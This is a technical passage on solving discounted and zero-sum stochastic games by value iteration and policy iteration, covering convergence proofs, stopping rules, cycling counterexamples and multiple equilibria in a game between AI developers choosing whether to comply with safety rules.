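An inspector who always checks site 1 will never catch a violator who always uses site 2, so the inspector does better by choosing at random. Any mixed action guarantees the inspector the lowest expected payoff it gives across the columns, since the violator may choose that column. The value of the matrix game is the largest expected payoff that the row player can guarantee with a mixed action. By the minimax theorem, the column player can hold the row player to this amount.

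A linear program finds the value. Let gᵢⱼ be the entry in row i and column j, and let xᵢ be the probability of row i. The program is:

maximise w
subject to Σᵢ xᵢ·gᵢⱼ ≥ w for every column j,
Σᵢ xᵢ = 1 and every xᵢ ≥ 0.

Here w is the guaranteed payoff, and there is one constraint for each column the opponent might choose. The program is linear in its unknowns, w and the probabilities, so standard software can solve it.

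When V = 0.5, the payoff after a miss is 0.4. If the inspector checks site 1 with probability x, the two constraints are w ≤ 0.4 + 0.6x and w ≤ 1 − 0.6x. The first bound rises with x and the second falls, so w is largest where they meet, at x = 0.5, which gives a value of 0.7.

### Shapley's operator

Shapley built his proof on an update that solves one matrix game per state. For any value function V, the updated value of state s is

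(TV)(s) = val[ u(s, i, j) + δ · Σ P(s′ | s, i, j) · V(s′) ],

where u is the first player's stage payoff, i and j are the two players' actions, and val is the value of the matrix with these entries. T is now known as Shapley's operator. Value iteration for a two-player zero-sum game applies it repeatedly:

1. Choose a starting value V₀(s) for every state.
2. In every state, write down the matrix of totals, with a row for each of the first player's actions and a column for each of the second player's.
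3. Solve the linear program for each matrix, and let Vₖ₊₁(s) be the value for state s.
4. If the values have changed by little enough, stop. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the new values.
5. In each state, let both players use their optimal mixed actions in the last matrix.

If the players take turns, only one of them has a choice in each state. The matrix then has a single column or a single row, and its value is the largest or smallest entry, respectively. *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games* (Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick, 2010) defines the update in this simpler form. If the second player never has a choice, every matrix has one column and the algorithm is the same as the planner's.

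In the inspection game, the two sites are interchangeable, so each player chooses each site with probability one half in every sweep. The update is

Vₖ₊₁ = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8Vₖ = 0.5 + 0.4Vₖ.

Starting from 0, value iteration gives 0.5, 0.7, 0.78 and 0.812. The limit solves V = 0.5 + 0.4V, so it is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.833.

### The contraction proof

Let V and W be any two value functions, and let d be the largest difference between them in any state:

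d = ‖V − W‖ = max over s of |V(s) − W(s)|.

The claim is that after one update, the two functions differ by at most δd in every state.

The first step is to compare a single entry of the matrix for state s, calculated once with V and once with W. The stage payoff is the same in both, so the entries differ by

δ · |Σ P(s′ | s, i, j) · (V(s′) − W(s′))| ≤ δd.

The inequality holds because the sum is a weighted average of differences, none larger than d.

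The second step is to show that if the corresponding entries of two matrices G and H differ by at most c, so do their values. Suppose the row player plays in G a mixed action that guarantees val H in H. Against every column, this action earns at most c less in G than in H, so it guarantees at least val H − c in G. Since val G is the best guarantee in G, val G ≥ val H − c. Swapping G and H gives val H ≥ val G − c.

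Setting c = δd gives

‖TV − TW‖ ≤ δ‖V − W‖.

An update is a contraction if it multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most a fixed factor below 1. In the inspection game, for example, one sweep changes guesses of 0 and 1 to 0.5 and 0.9. The distance between them falls from 1 to 0.4, although the proof only requires it to fall to 0.8 or less.

The proof also covers a single decision-maker, in which case each matrix has one column. For Shapley's original games, Kalogiannis gives the factor as 1 − s, where s is the smallest stopping probability. The second step relies on the zero-sum assumption, since equilibrium payoffs in general-sum games need not satisfy such an inequality.

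### Why a value exists and is unique

Each sweep changes the values by at most δ times as much as the previous sweep did. If the first sweep changes no value by more than 3 and δ = 0.9, then the changes to any value add up to at most 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 30. The values can't grow without limit or swing back and forth forever, so they settle at some V\*. Another sweep leaves V\* unchanged, so TV\* = V\*.

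Only one function can be unchanged by the update. If there were two, the update would leave the distance between them the same, but a contraction must reduce it. This argument is part of the proof of the Banach fixed-point theorem, which also shows that the starting guess doesn't affect the limit.

It remains to show that V\* is the value of the game. Suppose that in every state, the first player uses the optimal mixed action from the matrix built with V\*. Imagine that play stops after t periods and that the first player then receives a final payment of V\*(s′), where s′ is the state reached. In the last period, the mixed action guarantees V\* of the current state, because TV\* = V\*. The same is true one period earlier, and so on back to the start. The first player can therefore guarantee V\*(s) from the starting state s against any strategy of the second player, including one that depends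 on the whole history.

In the actual game, play continues instead of ending with a final payment, but anything after t periods counts for only δᵗ as much. If M is again the largest stage payoff in absolute value, replacing the final payment with continued play changes the total by at most 2δᵗM/(1 − δ). This goes to 0 as t grows, so the first player can guarantee V\*(s) in the actual game too. By the same reasoning for the second player, the first can't guarantee more. Both players therefore have stationary optimal strategies.

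In the inspection game, an inspector who picks a site at random succeeds with probability 0.5 in each period, even if the violator studies every past check. The inspector's expected payoff is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4² × 0.5 + …, or 0.833. A violator who picks at random limits any inspector to the same expected payoff.

### How large the error can be

V\* doesn't change when updated, so comparing it with Vₖ gives an error bound straight away:

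‖Vₖ − V\*‖ ≤ δᵏ · ‖V₀ − V\*‖.

The true values lie between −M/(1 − δ) and M/(1 − δ), so starting from 0 gives an initial error of at most M/(1 − δ). With M = 3 and δ = 0.9, the error after k sweeps is at most 30 × 0.9ᵏ. The planner's error in Open equals this bound. Joint compliance keeps the game in Open with certainty, so each sweep leaves nine tenths of the previous error.

In the inspection game, each iteration multiplies the error by 0.4, although the general bound guarantees only 0.8. A miss passes on 0.8 of the error in V, but a match ends the game and gives a payoff of exactly 1, whatever the current estimate of V. Both players choose at random, so a miss happens half the time, and the overall factor is half of 0.8. The general bound also covers games in which play always continues, so it can be loose for games that are likely to end soon.

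Errors in the values can also lead to a poor choice of action. If every value is within ε of the truth, each total in step 2 is within δε, so the chosen action is at most 2δε worse than the best one. Making a mistake of this size in every period lowers the total discounted payoff by at most 2δε/(1 − δ), which is 0.18 when ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.9. The planner will still choose correctly, because the next-best option in Open is worth 3.3 less than the best, and errors of 0.01 can change that difference by at most 0.018.

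### When to stop

The initial error is usually unknown, but the change in the last sweep is easy to measure. Let c be the largest change in any state during the last sweep, and e the largest error after it. Before the sweep, the error was at most e + c. The sweep reduced it by a factor of δ or better, so e ≤ δ(e + c), and hence

e ≤ δc/(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.9, the error can be nine times as large as the last change. An analyst who wants the planner's values to within 0.01 should therefore continue until the last change is below 0.01/9, or about 0.0011, which takes 76 sweeps. Stopping as soon as the change is below 0.01, after 56 sweeps, leaves an error of 0.08. Hansen and colleagues write the algorithm so that it stops once the last change falls below a chosen ε, which should be set to the desired accuracy multiplied by (1 − δ)/δ.

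The stopping rule based on the last change can also save sweeps. In the inspection game, the value lies between 0 and 1, so starting from 0 gives an initial error of at most 1. Guaranteeing an accuracy of 0.01 with the bound δᵏ would then take 21 sweeps. The rule based on the last change stops after seven, although five would have been enough.

Value iteration can also bound V\* from both sides. Raising the guess for any state never lowers the value of a matrix, so values that start too high never fall below V\*. Starting from 1, the inspection game gives 0.9, 0.86, 0.844 and 0.838. After four sweeps from each side, the true value must lie between 0.812 and 0.838. In any discounted game, each sweep multiplies the gap between the two sequences by at most δ, so the gap approaches zero.

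### Why patience makes the calculation slower

The bound guarantees that the error falls by a factor of F after ln F/ln(1/δ) sweeps. For δ close to 1, this is roughly ln F/(1 − δ), so if 1 − δ is ten times smaller, about ten times as many sweeps are needed. The planner's values also grow with δ, which makes the initial error larger. At δ = 0.99, Open is worth 300 per developer and the calculation takes 1,026 sweeps to come within 0.01. At δ = 0.999, Open is worth 3,000 and the calculation takes 12,606 sweeps.

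Shorter periods have the same effect, because they bring δ closer to 1. A monthly model needs 12 times as many sweeps as a yearly one for the same reduction in error, even though the developers are equally patient. *Computing the smallest fixed point of order-preserving nonexpansive mappings* (2008) notes that policy iteration can be much faster when the contraction factor is close to 1 or the starting guess is far from the answer.

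### Cost per sweep and total running time

With S states and A actions in each, a sweep for one decision-maker takes about S²A multiplications if every action can lead to every state, or about SAb if each action can lead to only b states. Suppose a single planner chooses for the five developers described earlier, with their 3.2 million joint states and 32 combinations of actions. If each developer's level either stays the same or rises by one, there are also 32 possible next states. One sweep then takes about 3.3 billion multiplications, and 76 sweeps take about 250 billion, which is feasible on one computer. With ten developers, just storing one value per state would take about 80 terabytes.

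In a zero-sum game with simultaneous moves, each sweep also requires solving a linear program at every state. If the player has m actions and the opponent has n, the program has m + 1 unknowns and one constraint for each of the opponent's n actions, plus the conditions on the probabilities.

For a fixed δ, each additional decimal place of accuracy takes the same number of sweeps, about 22 at δ = 0.9. Approximate solutions therefore take little computation unless δ is very close to 1. Farina (2024) makes the same point about two-player zero-sum games in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, and adds that the general problem remains open.

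Value iteration may approximate the value of a game without ever reaching it exactly. If the players move simultaneously, the exact value can be irrational even when every number defining the game is rational. Consider a game with one ongoing state, δ = 0.5 and two actions per player. If both players choose their first action, the first player receives 1 and the game continues. If both choose their second, the first player receives 1 and the game ends. Any other combination ends the game with a payoff of 0. The value is (√17 − 3)/2, or about 0.56, which value iteration approaches but never reaches from a rational starting guess.

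Hansen and colleagues credit Michael Littman with a bound for turn-based games that comes essentially from value iteration. For a fixed δ, the running time is at most polynomial in the length of the input, which includes the digits of the payoffs and probabilities. Their own result is for strategy iteration, the two-player form of policy iteration. Its bound on the number of arithmetic operations, also for a fixed δ, depends only on the numbers of states and actions.

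Loff and Skomra report that when δ can be arbitrarily close to 1, no known algorithm for turn-based games is guaranteed to run in polynomial time. Value iteration and policy iteration work well in practice, but the best-known versions take exponential time on some specially constructed games. Loff and Skomra prove that, in deterministic games, a version of value iteration runs in polynomial time with high probability if one adds a small random error to each payoff. Chance plays no part in choosing the next state in a deterministic game, so the proof wouldn't cover a model with random incidents.

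### Stopping without discounting

An analyst may want to know the probability that a disaster ever happens. This leads to a reachability game, in which one player tries to maximise the probability of reaching a target state and the other tries to minimise it. This game has no discount factor, so the stopping rule above does not apply. The rule's multiplier, δ/(1 − δ), grows without limit as δ approaches 1.

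Stopping value iteration when the last change is small can give an answer far from the true value, even when there are no choices to make. Suppose an inspector has a probability of 0.001 of finding a hidden laboratory in each period, and keeps searching until she finds it. She will eventually find it with probability 1. Starting from 0, the first sweep gives 0.001, so an analyst who stops when the last change is below 0.01 would stop there and report 0.001.

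Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025), in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games*, look for a reliable rule for games with simultaneous moves. Values that start from 0 do converge to the right answer from below, but an upper bound may never come down to meet them. They show this with a game in which one player hides from an opponent who has a single snowball and wants to get home dry. In each period, the first player hides or runs, and the opponent throws or waits:

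- If the player hides and the opponent throws, the snowball is gone and the player gets home.
- If the player hides and the opponent waits, nothing changes.
- If the player runs and the opponent throws, the player gets wet and loses.
- If the player runs and the opponent waits, the player gets home, stays put or falls and gets wet, each with probability one third.

The true value is 0.5. The lower bound starts at 0, rises to 0.25, then 0.36, and approaches 0.5. The upper bound starts at 1 and stays there. If the guess is 1, hiding appears to be worth 1 whatever the opponent does, so the update returns 1. That appearance is wrong because a player who always hides never gets home if the opponent always waits.

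The update leaves every number from 0.5 to 1 unchanged, so both the contraction and the uniqueness argument fail. *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* gives a similar absorbing game in which this holds for every number from 0 to 1. With discounting, each further period of hiding would multiply the apparent value by δ, and the upper bound would have to fall.

The ordinary upper bound may not converge to the true value if the game has groups of states in which play can remain for ever when both players cooperate. Grobelna and colleagues prove that it does converge if the outcome is already settled in every such group. For other games, they add a step to each sweep that lowers the upper bound within a group to a level that the maximising player could justify by leaving the group. The algorithm stops when the upper and lower bounds are within ε of each other, with the true value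 between them.

Two earlier proposals for such a rule had failed. One sometimes produced upper bounds below the true value, and the other didn't always converge. Even with a sound rule, the number of sweeps can be doubly exponential in the number of states.

Adding a little discounting in order to use the ordinary rule can change the answer considerably. In the search for the hidden laboratory, a discount factor of 0.999 reduces the value from 1 to about 0.5, because the search takes 1,000 periods on average. To keep the value close to 1, the gap between the discount factor and 1 has to be much smaller than the chance of discovery in each period, and the guaranteed rate of convergence is then very slow.

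## Policy iteration and when it can cycle

Policy iteration revises a strategy directly rather than refining an estimate of the values. It calculates the exact value of the current strategy, changes the strategy wherever doing so would increase that value, and stops when no change helps. For a single decision-maker, this always ends with an optimal strategy. The method extends naturally to two opposed players in two ways. One is reliable but slow, while the other is much faster but can cycle through the same strategies forever.

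### Howard's algorithm

Ronald Howard published the algorithm for one decision-maker in 1960. It starts from any stationary strategy σ that picks one action in each state:

1. Evaluate the strategy by solving the equations V(s) = u(s, σ(s)) + δ · Σ P(s′ | s, σ(s)) · V(s′), one for each state.
2. In every state, use these values to compare the actions by today's payoff plus the discounted average value of the next state. Switch to the action with the largest total, but keep the current action if it ties for the largest.
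3. If no action has changed, stop. Otherwise, return to step 1 with the new strategy.

Step 1 has as many linear equations as unknowns, and they always have exactly one solution because δ is below 1. Hansen and colleagues point out that without the rule about ties, the algorithm might never stop, because it could keep switching between two equally good actions.

### A developer's best reply

Suppose that developer B always complies, and that A starts with the strategy of always cutting in Open. A's values satisfy

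V(Open) = 5 + 0.9 × [0.8 · V(Open) + 0.2 · V(Restricted)]
V(Restricted) = 0.9 × [0.1 · V(Open) + 0.9 · V(Restricted)].

The second equation implies that Restricted is worth about 0.474 times as much as Open, whatever A does in Open. Substituting this into the first equation gives values of 25.68 for Open and 12.16 for Restricted. Complying once in Open and then returning to cutting would be worth 3 + 0.9 × 25.68 = 26.11, which is more than 25.68, so A switches to complying.

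Open is now worth 30 and Restricted 14.21. Cutting once would be worth 5 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 14.21) = 29.16, which is less than 30, so the algorithm stops after two evaluations. Value iteration, starting from 0, would select cutting in its first four sweeps and complying from the fifth onward. The early sweeps solve a game with only a few periods left, in which A has little future income to lose.

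If B always cuts, A's best response changes. When A starts by always complying, it earns nothing in any period, so both states are worth 0. Cutting once would earn 1, so A switches to always cutting, which makes Open worth 3.45 and Restricted worth 1.64. Complying once in Open would then be worth only 2.78, so A keeps cutting.

A's best response depends on how much value it would lose under a restriction. Cutting raises the chance of a restriction by 20 percentage points, which reduces A's expected future value by 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 times the difference in value between Open and Restricted. In the first evaluation, against a compliant rival, that difference is 13.51, so the expected loss is 2.43, more than the immediate gain of 2. Against a rival that always cuts, the difference is only 1.82, so the expected loss is 0.33, less than the immediate gain of 1.

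### Why the algorithm stops

Let V be the value of the old strategy and σ′ the strategy after step 2. By construction, following σ′ for one period and the old strategy afterwards is worth at least V in every state. Following σ′ for two periods is worth at least as much as following it for one, because the second period replaces a continuation worth V with one worth at least V. The same argument applies to each further period. Because discounting makes payoffs in the distant future count for almost nothing, following σ′ for ever is also worth at least V in every state, and more than V in any state where the switch brought a strict gain.

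The values therefore never fall, and at least one rises whenever the strategy changes, so no strategy can come back. With A actions in each of S states, there are only A^S strategies of this kind, so the algorithm must stop. When it stops, no action beats the current one in any state. V then satisfies the Bellman equation, whose only solution is the optimal value function, so the strategy is optimal.

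The same argument gives a rate of convergence. Each round raises the values at least as much as one sweep of value iteration would from the same starting point. After k rounds the error is therefore at most δᵏ times the initial error, and usually much smaller.

Each round takes more computation than a sweep, though. For the planner with five developers and 3.2 million joint states, solving the equations by ordinary elimination would take about 10¹⁹ multiplications. A common compromise is to evaluate the strategy approximately by running several sweeps with the actions held fixed. Each of these sweeps considers one combination of actions per state instead of 32, so it takes about 100 million multiplications instead of 3.3 billion. With one decision-maker, this compromise keeps value iteration's worst-case rate of convergence.

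### Fixing one player in a zero-sum game

In a zero-sum game, once the first player commits to a stationary strategy, the second faces a Markov decision process. Hoffman and Karp used this in *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (1966), for games judged by their long-run average payoff, and others adapted the method to discounted games. In the discounted version, which Bertsekas (2021), in *Distributed Asynchronous Policy Iteration for Sequential Zero-Sum Games and Minimax Control*, sets out, each round has two steps:

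1. Take the first player's current strategy, which may be mixed, and solve the second player's whole problem against it. The resulting values are what the first player's strategy guarantees.
2. In each state, solve the matrix game that uses these values for the next state. The first player's optimal mixed actions form the new strategy.

In the inspection game, suppose the inspector starts by always checking site 1. The violator replies by always using site 2, so the guarantee is 0. The matrix then has 1 where the sites match and 0 elsewhere, and the inspector does best by picking a site at random. Against a random inspector, the violator's choice makes no difference, so the new guarantee already equals the value of the game, 0.833.

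The guarantees never fall, for much the same reason as in Howard's algorithm. If the first player uses the new mixed actions for one period and then returns to the old strategy, she secures at least the old guarantee, whatever the second player does. Repeating this argument shows that using the new actions in every period does too. Each round also raises the guarantees at least as much as one application of Shapley's operator would, so they converge by the contraction argument, whether the players move simultaneously or in turn.

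Policy iteration is sure to finish only in the turn-based version, where the first player needs no mixed actions and the number of strategies is therefore finite. With simultaneous moves there are infinitely many mixed actions, and Hansen and colleagues note that the method may only approximate the answer. An example is the game whose value is (√17 − 3)/2, or about 0.5616. If the first player starts by choosing each row half the time, the successive guarantees are 0.5, 0.5556 and 0.5610, the same numbers that value iteration produces. The second player's best reply always ends that game at once, so solving the second player's whole problem is no better than a single sweep of value iteration.

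The main drawback is that the first step takes a lot of computation, since every round requires solving a complete Markov decision process. Bertsekas describes a variant by the mathematician J. van der Wal that needs less computation because it runs only a limited number of sweeps on the second player's problem.

### Fixing both players at once

In 1969, Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed a method that needs less computation per iteration. The first step holds both players' strategies fixed and evaluates them, which only requires solving linear equations, as in Howard's algorithm. The second step solves the matrix game in each state and gives both players their optimal mixed actions.

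This method converges very quickly when it works. In the game with value (√17 − 3)/2, if both players start by choosing each action half the time, the first evaluation gives 0.5714 and the second gives 0.561555, within 0.000003 of the true value. The Hoffman–Karp method is still off by 0.006 after two rounds.

Policy iteration is fast because it uses Newton's method, which replaces a curve with its tangent at the current guess, solves the simpler equation and repeats from the result. Here the equation is V = TV, where T is Shapley's operator. Fixing both players' actions replaces TV with a linear function that touches it at the current guess, and the evaluation step solves the resulting linear equation. Near the solution of a smooth equation, Newton's method roughly squares the error at each step.

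Newton's method can also overshoot. With one decision-maker, TV is the largest of several linear functions, one for each choice of actions. Each lies on or below TV, so its solution never exceeds the true value. With an opponent who minimises, a linear function can lie above TV in some places and below it in others, so its solution can be too high or too low. Bertsekas also notes that a new pair of strategies need not improve on the old pair in any clear sense, so the proof for Howard's algorithm has no counterpart here.

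In 1978, van der Wal published a counterexample in which the method never converges. Bertsekas describes it as a game with one ongoing state and one in which the game has ended, where the method oscillates. A game of the same form, with invented numbers, shows how this happens. A regulator is pursuing a developer over a past breach, and δ = 0.9. In each period, the regulator either waits or demands payment. If it demands payment, the developer either pays 10 to close the case for good or pays 2 to keep it open. Let V be the regulator's value of an open case:

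| | Developer would settle | Developer would postpone |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator waits | 0.9V | 0.9V |
| Regulator demands payment | 10 | 2 + 0.9V |

The true value is 10. The regulator should demand payment and the developer should settle, because paying 2 in every period would cost 20 in total. Starting from a guess of 0, however, the Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak method runs as follows:

- With V = 0, postponing appears to cost 2 and settling 10. The regulator demands payment and the developer postpones. If both do this for ever, the case is worth 2/0.1 = 20.
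- With V = 20, waiting appears to be worth 18 to the regulator, while demanding payment could bring only 10 if the developer settles. The regulator waits. If it does this for ever, the case is worth 0.

The method is back where it started and will alternate between 0 and 20 forever. It cycles because each evaluation assumes both players will stick to actions that at least one of them would want to change. Randomisation is not the cause, since neither player needs a mixed action at any point.

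The Hoffman–Karp method avoids this because the developer reconsiders its reply before each evaluation. If the regulator starts by waiting, the first guarantee is 0 and the regulator switches to demanding payment. The developer then compares 10 with 20 and settles, so the guarantee is 10 and the next round changes nothing. Value iteration also reaches 10, in its seventh sweep.

### Shorter steps and other repairs

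Filar and Tolwinski tried to repair the method in 1991 by shortening its steps. Their algorithm measures progress with the residual, which is the change that one application of Shapley's operator would make to the current guess. The residual is zero in every state only at the true values. The algorithm first tries the full Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak step. If this doesn't reduce the sum of squared residuals enough, it tries a fixed fraction of the step, then a smaller fraction, until one does.

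This works in the regulator's game. The residual is 2 at a guess of 0 and −2 at a guess of 20, so the full step doesn't reduce its size and fails the test. If the algorithm then halves the step, it reaches 10, where the residual is zero.

Filar and Tolwinski also published a proof that their algorithm always converges. According to Winnicki and Srikant (2023), in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning In Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Pérolat and colleagues found that the proof assumes the sum of squared residuals is smooth, which it generally isn't. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2025) then constructed a game in which the algorithm fails, in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*.

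Their game has three states and a discount factor of 0.6. The game never leaves states 2 and 3 once it enters them, and they pay the first player −0.5 and 0.5 per period, respectively. In state 1, the first player receives about −0.71, and the second player chooses whether to move to state 2 or state 3. All guesses start at 0, so the two destinations look equally good. Suppose the algorithm breaks the tie in favour of state 3. The full step would change the guesses for states 2 and 3 to −1.25 and 1.25, respectively.

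Taking any fraction α of this step makes state 2 the better destination for the second player. The residual in state 1 then grows by more than the other two shrink, and the sum of squares rises by about 0.12α + 1.13α². Because this increase is positive for every α above 0, the search for an acceptable step never ends. Badger and colleagues give a similar example for the starting guess that Filar and Tolwinski prescribed.

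Only the second player has a choice in this game, so it is a Markov decision process. The safeguard against cycling causes the failure here, whereas Howard's algorithm takes the full step, switches because state 2 is then better, and finishes after two evaluations.

Badger and colleagues propose a different safeguard. Their algorithm calculates the full Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak step and checks the largest residual at the result. If the residual has fallen by at least the factor δ, the algorithm accepts the step. If not, it either improves the result with a limited number of value iteration sweeps or discards it and performs one sweep from the old guess. Every round therefore makes at least as much progress as value iteration guarantees, so the algorithm cannot cycle. In the regulator's game, the version that discards poor steps rejects 20 six times and reaches 10 in the seventh round.

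They also timed the methods on randomly generated games with simultaneous moves. The table gives median running times in seconds.

| Method | 20–100 states | 200–1,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 3.4 | 253.0 |
| Hoffman–Karp | 0.5 | – |
| Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Filar–Tolwinski | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Badger and colleagues | 0.3 | 2.3 |

The larger games include discount factors up to 0.999, where value iteration is especially slow. Badger and colleagues ran only the faster methods on these games within their time limit, so there is no entry for Hoffman–Karp. They also ran value iteration as a reference and gave it extra time.

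The two methods without a valid guarantee did well on these random games, but the Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak method cycled on some inventory problems in which a decision-maker plays against an imaginary opponent who chooses the worst transition probabilities within set limits. A modeller who knows the probability of an AI incident only within a range could set up a similar game. An analyst can at least detect a cycle, because the largest residual stays well above zero, as in the regulator's game, where it is 2 in every round.

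Winnicki and Srikant's version of the Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak method looks further ahead by applying several value iteration sweeps to the current guess before choosing actions. They prove that it converges at an exponential rate. Six extra sweeps prevent cycling in the regulator's game, but five do not. The six sweeps turn a guess of 0 into 9.4 and a guess of 20 into 10.6, and at either value the regulator demands payment and the developer settles. Bertsekas instead gives each player a separate value function and lets them choose alternately within each stage. His version also converges, and several processors can work on different states without waiting for one another, but Winnicki and Srikant point out that it needs more storage.

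### How many rounds it can take

The number of possible strategies is a very weak limit on the number of rounds. For the planner with five developers, it is 32 multiplied by itself 3.2 million times. Yinyu Ye found a far better bound for Howard's algorithm with one decision-maker. With n states and m actions in total across all states, the number of rounds is at most proportional to

mn/(1 − δ) · log(n/(1 − δ)).

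Hansen and colleagues removed the factor n from the bound and proved that the improved bound also holds for the Hoffman–Karp type of method in zero-sum games where players take turns. The exact bound is (m + 1) · (1 + log(n²/(1 − δ))/log(1/δ)) rounds.

Their proof shows that bad actions are permanently eliminated, and it is easiest to follow with one decision-maker. An action's shortfall is how far its total falls below the best action's when the next state has its true value. Let c be the largest shortfall among the actions in the current strategy. No action in use loses more than c per period, so the errors in the values add up to at most nc/(1 − δ) over all states. Any later strategy that still used the action with shortfall c would have an error of at least c in that action's state. But each round multiplies the largest error by δ or less, so after enough rounds every error is below c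 and the action can't be used again. With two states and δ = 0.9, this takes at most about 35 rounds. Since there are only m actions to eliminate, the algorithm must finish.

For the planner with five developers, the formula gives an upper bound of about 31 billion rounds at δ = 0.9, so it is a poor guide to actual running times. It matters in theory because it rules out exponential growth when δ is fixed.

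The number of rounds can grow exponentially with the size of the game if δ can move towards 1 as the games get larger. Hansen and colleagues credit this result to Friedmann for turn-based games and to Fearnley for one decision-maker. With one decision-maker, a different algorithm by Ye still runs in polynomial time. For turn-based games, Loff and Skomra give the best known limit on the number of rounds as roughly 2 to the power √n, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.

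None of these bounds covers simultaneous moves. Badger and colleagues cite Hansen and colleagues for the claim that the Hoffman–Karp method takes polynomial time in general, but that proof applies only when players move in turn. If developers or inspectors act simultaneously, convergence at the rate δᵏ is guaranteed, but an exact answer is not.

Loff and Skomra's October 2026 result on deterministic turn-based games with small random errors in the payoffs also applies to policy iteration. If the payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and the errors are independent with standard deviation ρ, a version of policy iteration runs, with high probability, in time polynomial in n and 1/ρ.

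Their earlier proof required that the two players not have separate traps, but the new proof does not. A trap is a group of states in which one player can keep the game forever, whatever the other does. A contest in which either side could gain a permanent lead would violate the earlier condition, because the states after each side's victory form separate traps.

The argument uses games judged by their long-run average payoff. In general, δ must be exponentially close to 1 to guarantee that a discounted game has the same optimal strategies as its average-payoff version. Loff and Skomra show that once the random errors are added, a δ much further from 1 is usually enough. The number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − δ), so with such a δ it stays polynomial.

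## Why the convergence guarantees fail for rival developers

All the guarantees so far cover either a single decision-maker or two players with exactly opposed interests. The game between developers A and B fits neither case, because both gain if both comply and both lose if an incident halts deployment. Their game still has an equilibrium in stationary strategies, but value iteration and policy iteration may never reach one. When they do, the equilibrium they reach can depend on the starting guess.

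### Why an equilibrium exists

Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, starts from firms that compete for a market and revise their strategies every period. He proves that every discounted game with finitely many players, states and actions has an equilibrium in stationary strategies, possibly mixed. Each player may have a different discount factor. The proof runs as follows:

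1. Fix a stationary strategy for every player. Each player, taking the others' strategies as given, faces a Markov decision process, so the contraction argument gives that player exactly one optimal value function.
2. Use these values to find every mixed action that is optimal for each player in each state. These are the best replies. If two mixed actions are both optimal, so is any blend of them, so the set of best replies has no gaps.
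3. Show that the best replies vary continuously enough. If some strategies approach a limit and their best replies approach a limit too, the second limit is a best reply to the first.
4. Apply Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Under these conditions, at least one combination of strategies is a best reply to itself, which makes it an equilibrium.

The two-developer example has three equilibria in which both developers use the same strategy, a possibility the theorem leaves open. Suppose B cuts with probability q whenever the state is Open. A's best reply is to comply if q is below about 0.24 and to cut if q is above it. At 0.24 A is indifferent, so every mixture is a best reply. On a graph with q on the horizontal axis and A's probability of cutting on the vertical axis, A's best reply runs along the bottom, rises vertically at 0.24 and continues along the top. The three equilibria are where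 this line meets the diagonal, at q = 0, 0.24 and 1.

Kakutani's theorem guarantees at least one such point, but it doesn't establish how many there are or provide a way to find them. Repeatedly switching to the best reply is not a reliable way to find them. From q = 0.2 it jumps to 0, and from q = 0.3 it jumps to 1, so it finds the middle equilibrium only if it starts there.

Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, allows infinitely many actions, such as any speed of development between zero and one, if payoffs and transition probabilities vary continuously with the actions. Like Shapley, he assumes a minimum probability of stopping instead of a discount factor. Both theorems assume a finite number of states. With a continuum of states, some games have no stationary equilibrium, so putting a capability gap on a grid also ensures that one exists.

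### The Bellman–Nash conditions

For a single decision-maker, the Bellman equation picks the best action in each state. With several players, a Nash equilibrium takes the place of the best action. For each state s, write down a one-period game in which player i receives

Aᵢ(s, a) = uᵢ(s, a) + δ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vᵢ(s′),

which is the stage payoff plus the discounted value of the next state. Stationary strategies σ and value functions V₁, …, Vₙ form a Markov perfect equilibrium if two conditions hold in every state:

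- the mixed actions σ(s) are a Nash equilibrium of the game with payoffs Aᵢ(s, a);
- Vᵢ(s) is player i's expected payoff in that game when everyone plays σ(s).

*The Power Game* calls a solution of these conditions a Bellman–Nash fixed point. The difficulty is that the values determine the one-period games, and the equilibria of those games determine the values.

### Three equilibria in the two-developer example

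Let L be the value a developer loses when a restriction begins, which is its value in Open minus its value in Restricted. As before, each developer that cuts lowers every developer's expected future value by 0.18L. A developer therefore gains 2 − 0.18L by cutting if its rival complies and 1 − 0.18L if its rival cuts. Since Restricted is worth about 0.474 times as much as Open, L is 10/19 of the value of Open.

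In the policy iteration example, complying is the best reply to a rival that always complies, and cutting is the best reply to one that always cuts. Mutual compliance and mutual cutting are therefore both equilibria, with L at 15.79 in the first and only 1.82 in the second.

In the third equilibrium, each developer cuts with a probability q that leaves the other indifferent. The average gain from cutting must be zero, so 0.18L = 2 − q. A developer that complies against such a rival earns 3(1 − q) on average today and loses 0.18L with probability q, which gives

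V(Open) = 3(1 − q) + 0.9 · V(Open) − 0.18qL.

Substituting V(Open) = 1.9L and L = (2 − q)/0.18 gives q² − 3.944q + 0.889 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is q = 0.24.

| Equilibrium | Chance of cutting in Open | Value of Open | Value of Restricted | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 0 | 30.00 | 14.21 | 15.79 |
| Both mix | 0.24 | 18.58 | 8.80 | 9.78 |
| Both cut | 1 | 3.45 | 1.64 | 1.82 |

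There is no stationary equilibrium in which only one developer always cuts. The other would earn nothing in any period, so it would have nothing to lose from a restriction and would cut too.

The rules and payoffs are the same in all three rows, yet the value of Open is almost nine times as high in the first row as in the last. Expectations sustain each equilibrium, because a developer has a valuable business to protect if it expects compliance but not if it expects cutting.

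### What value iteration finds

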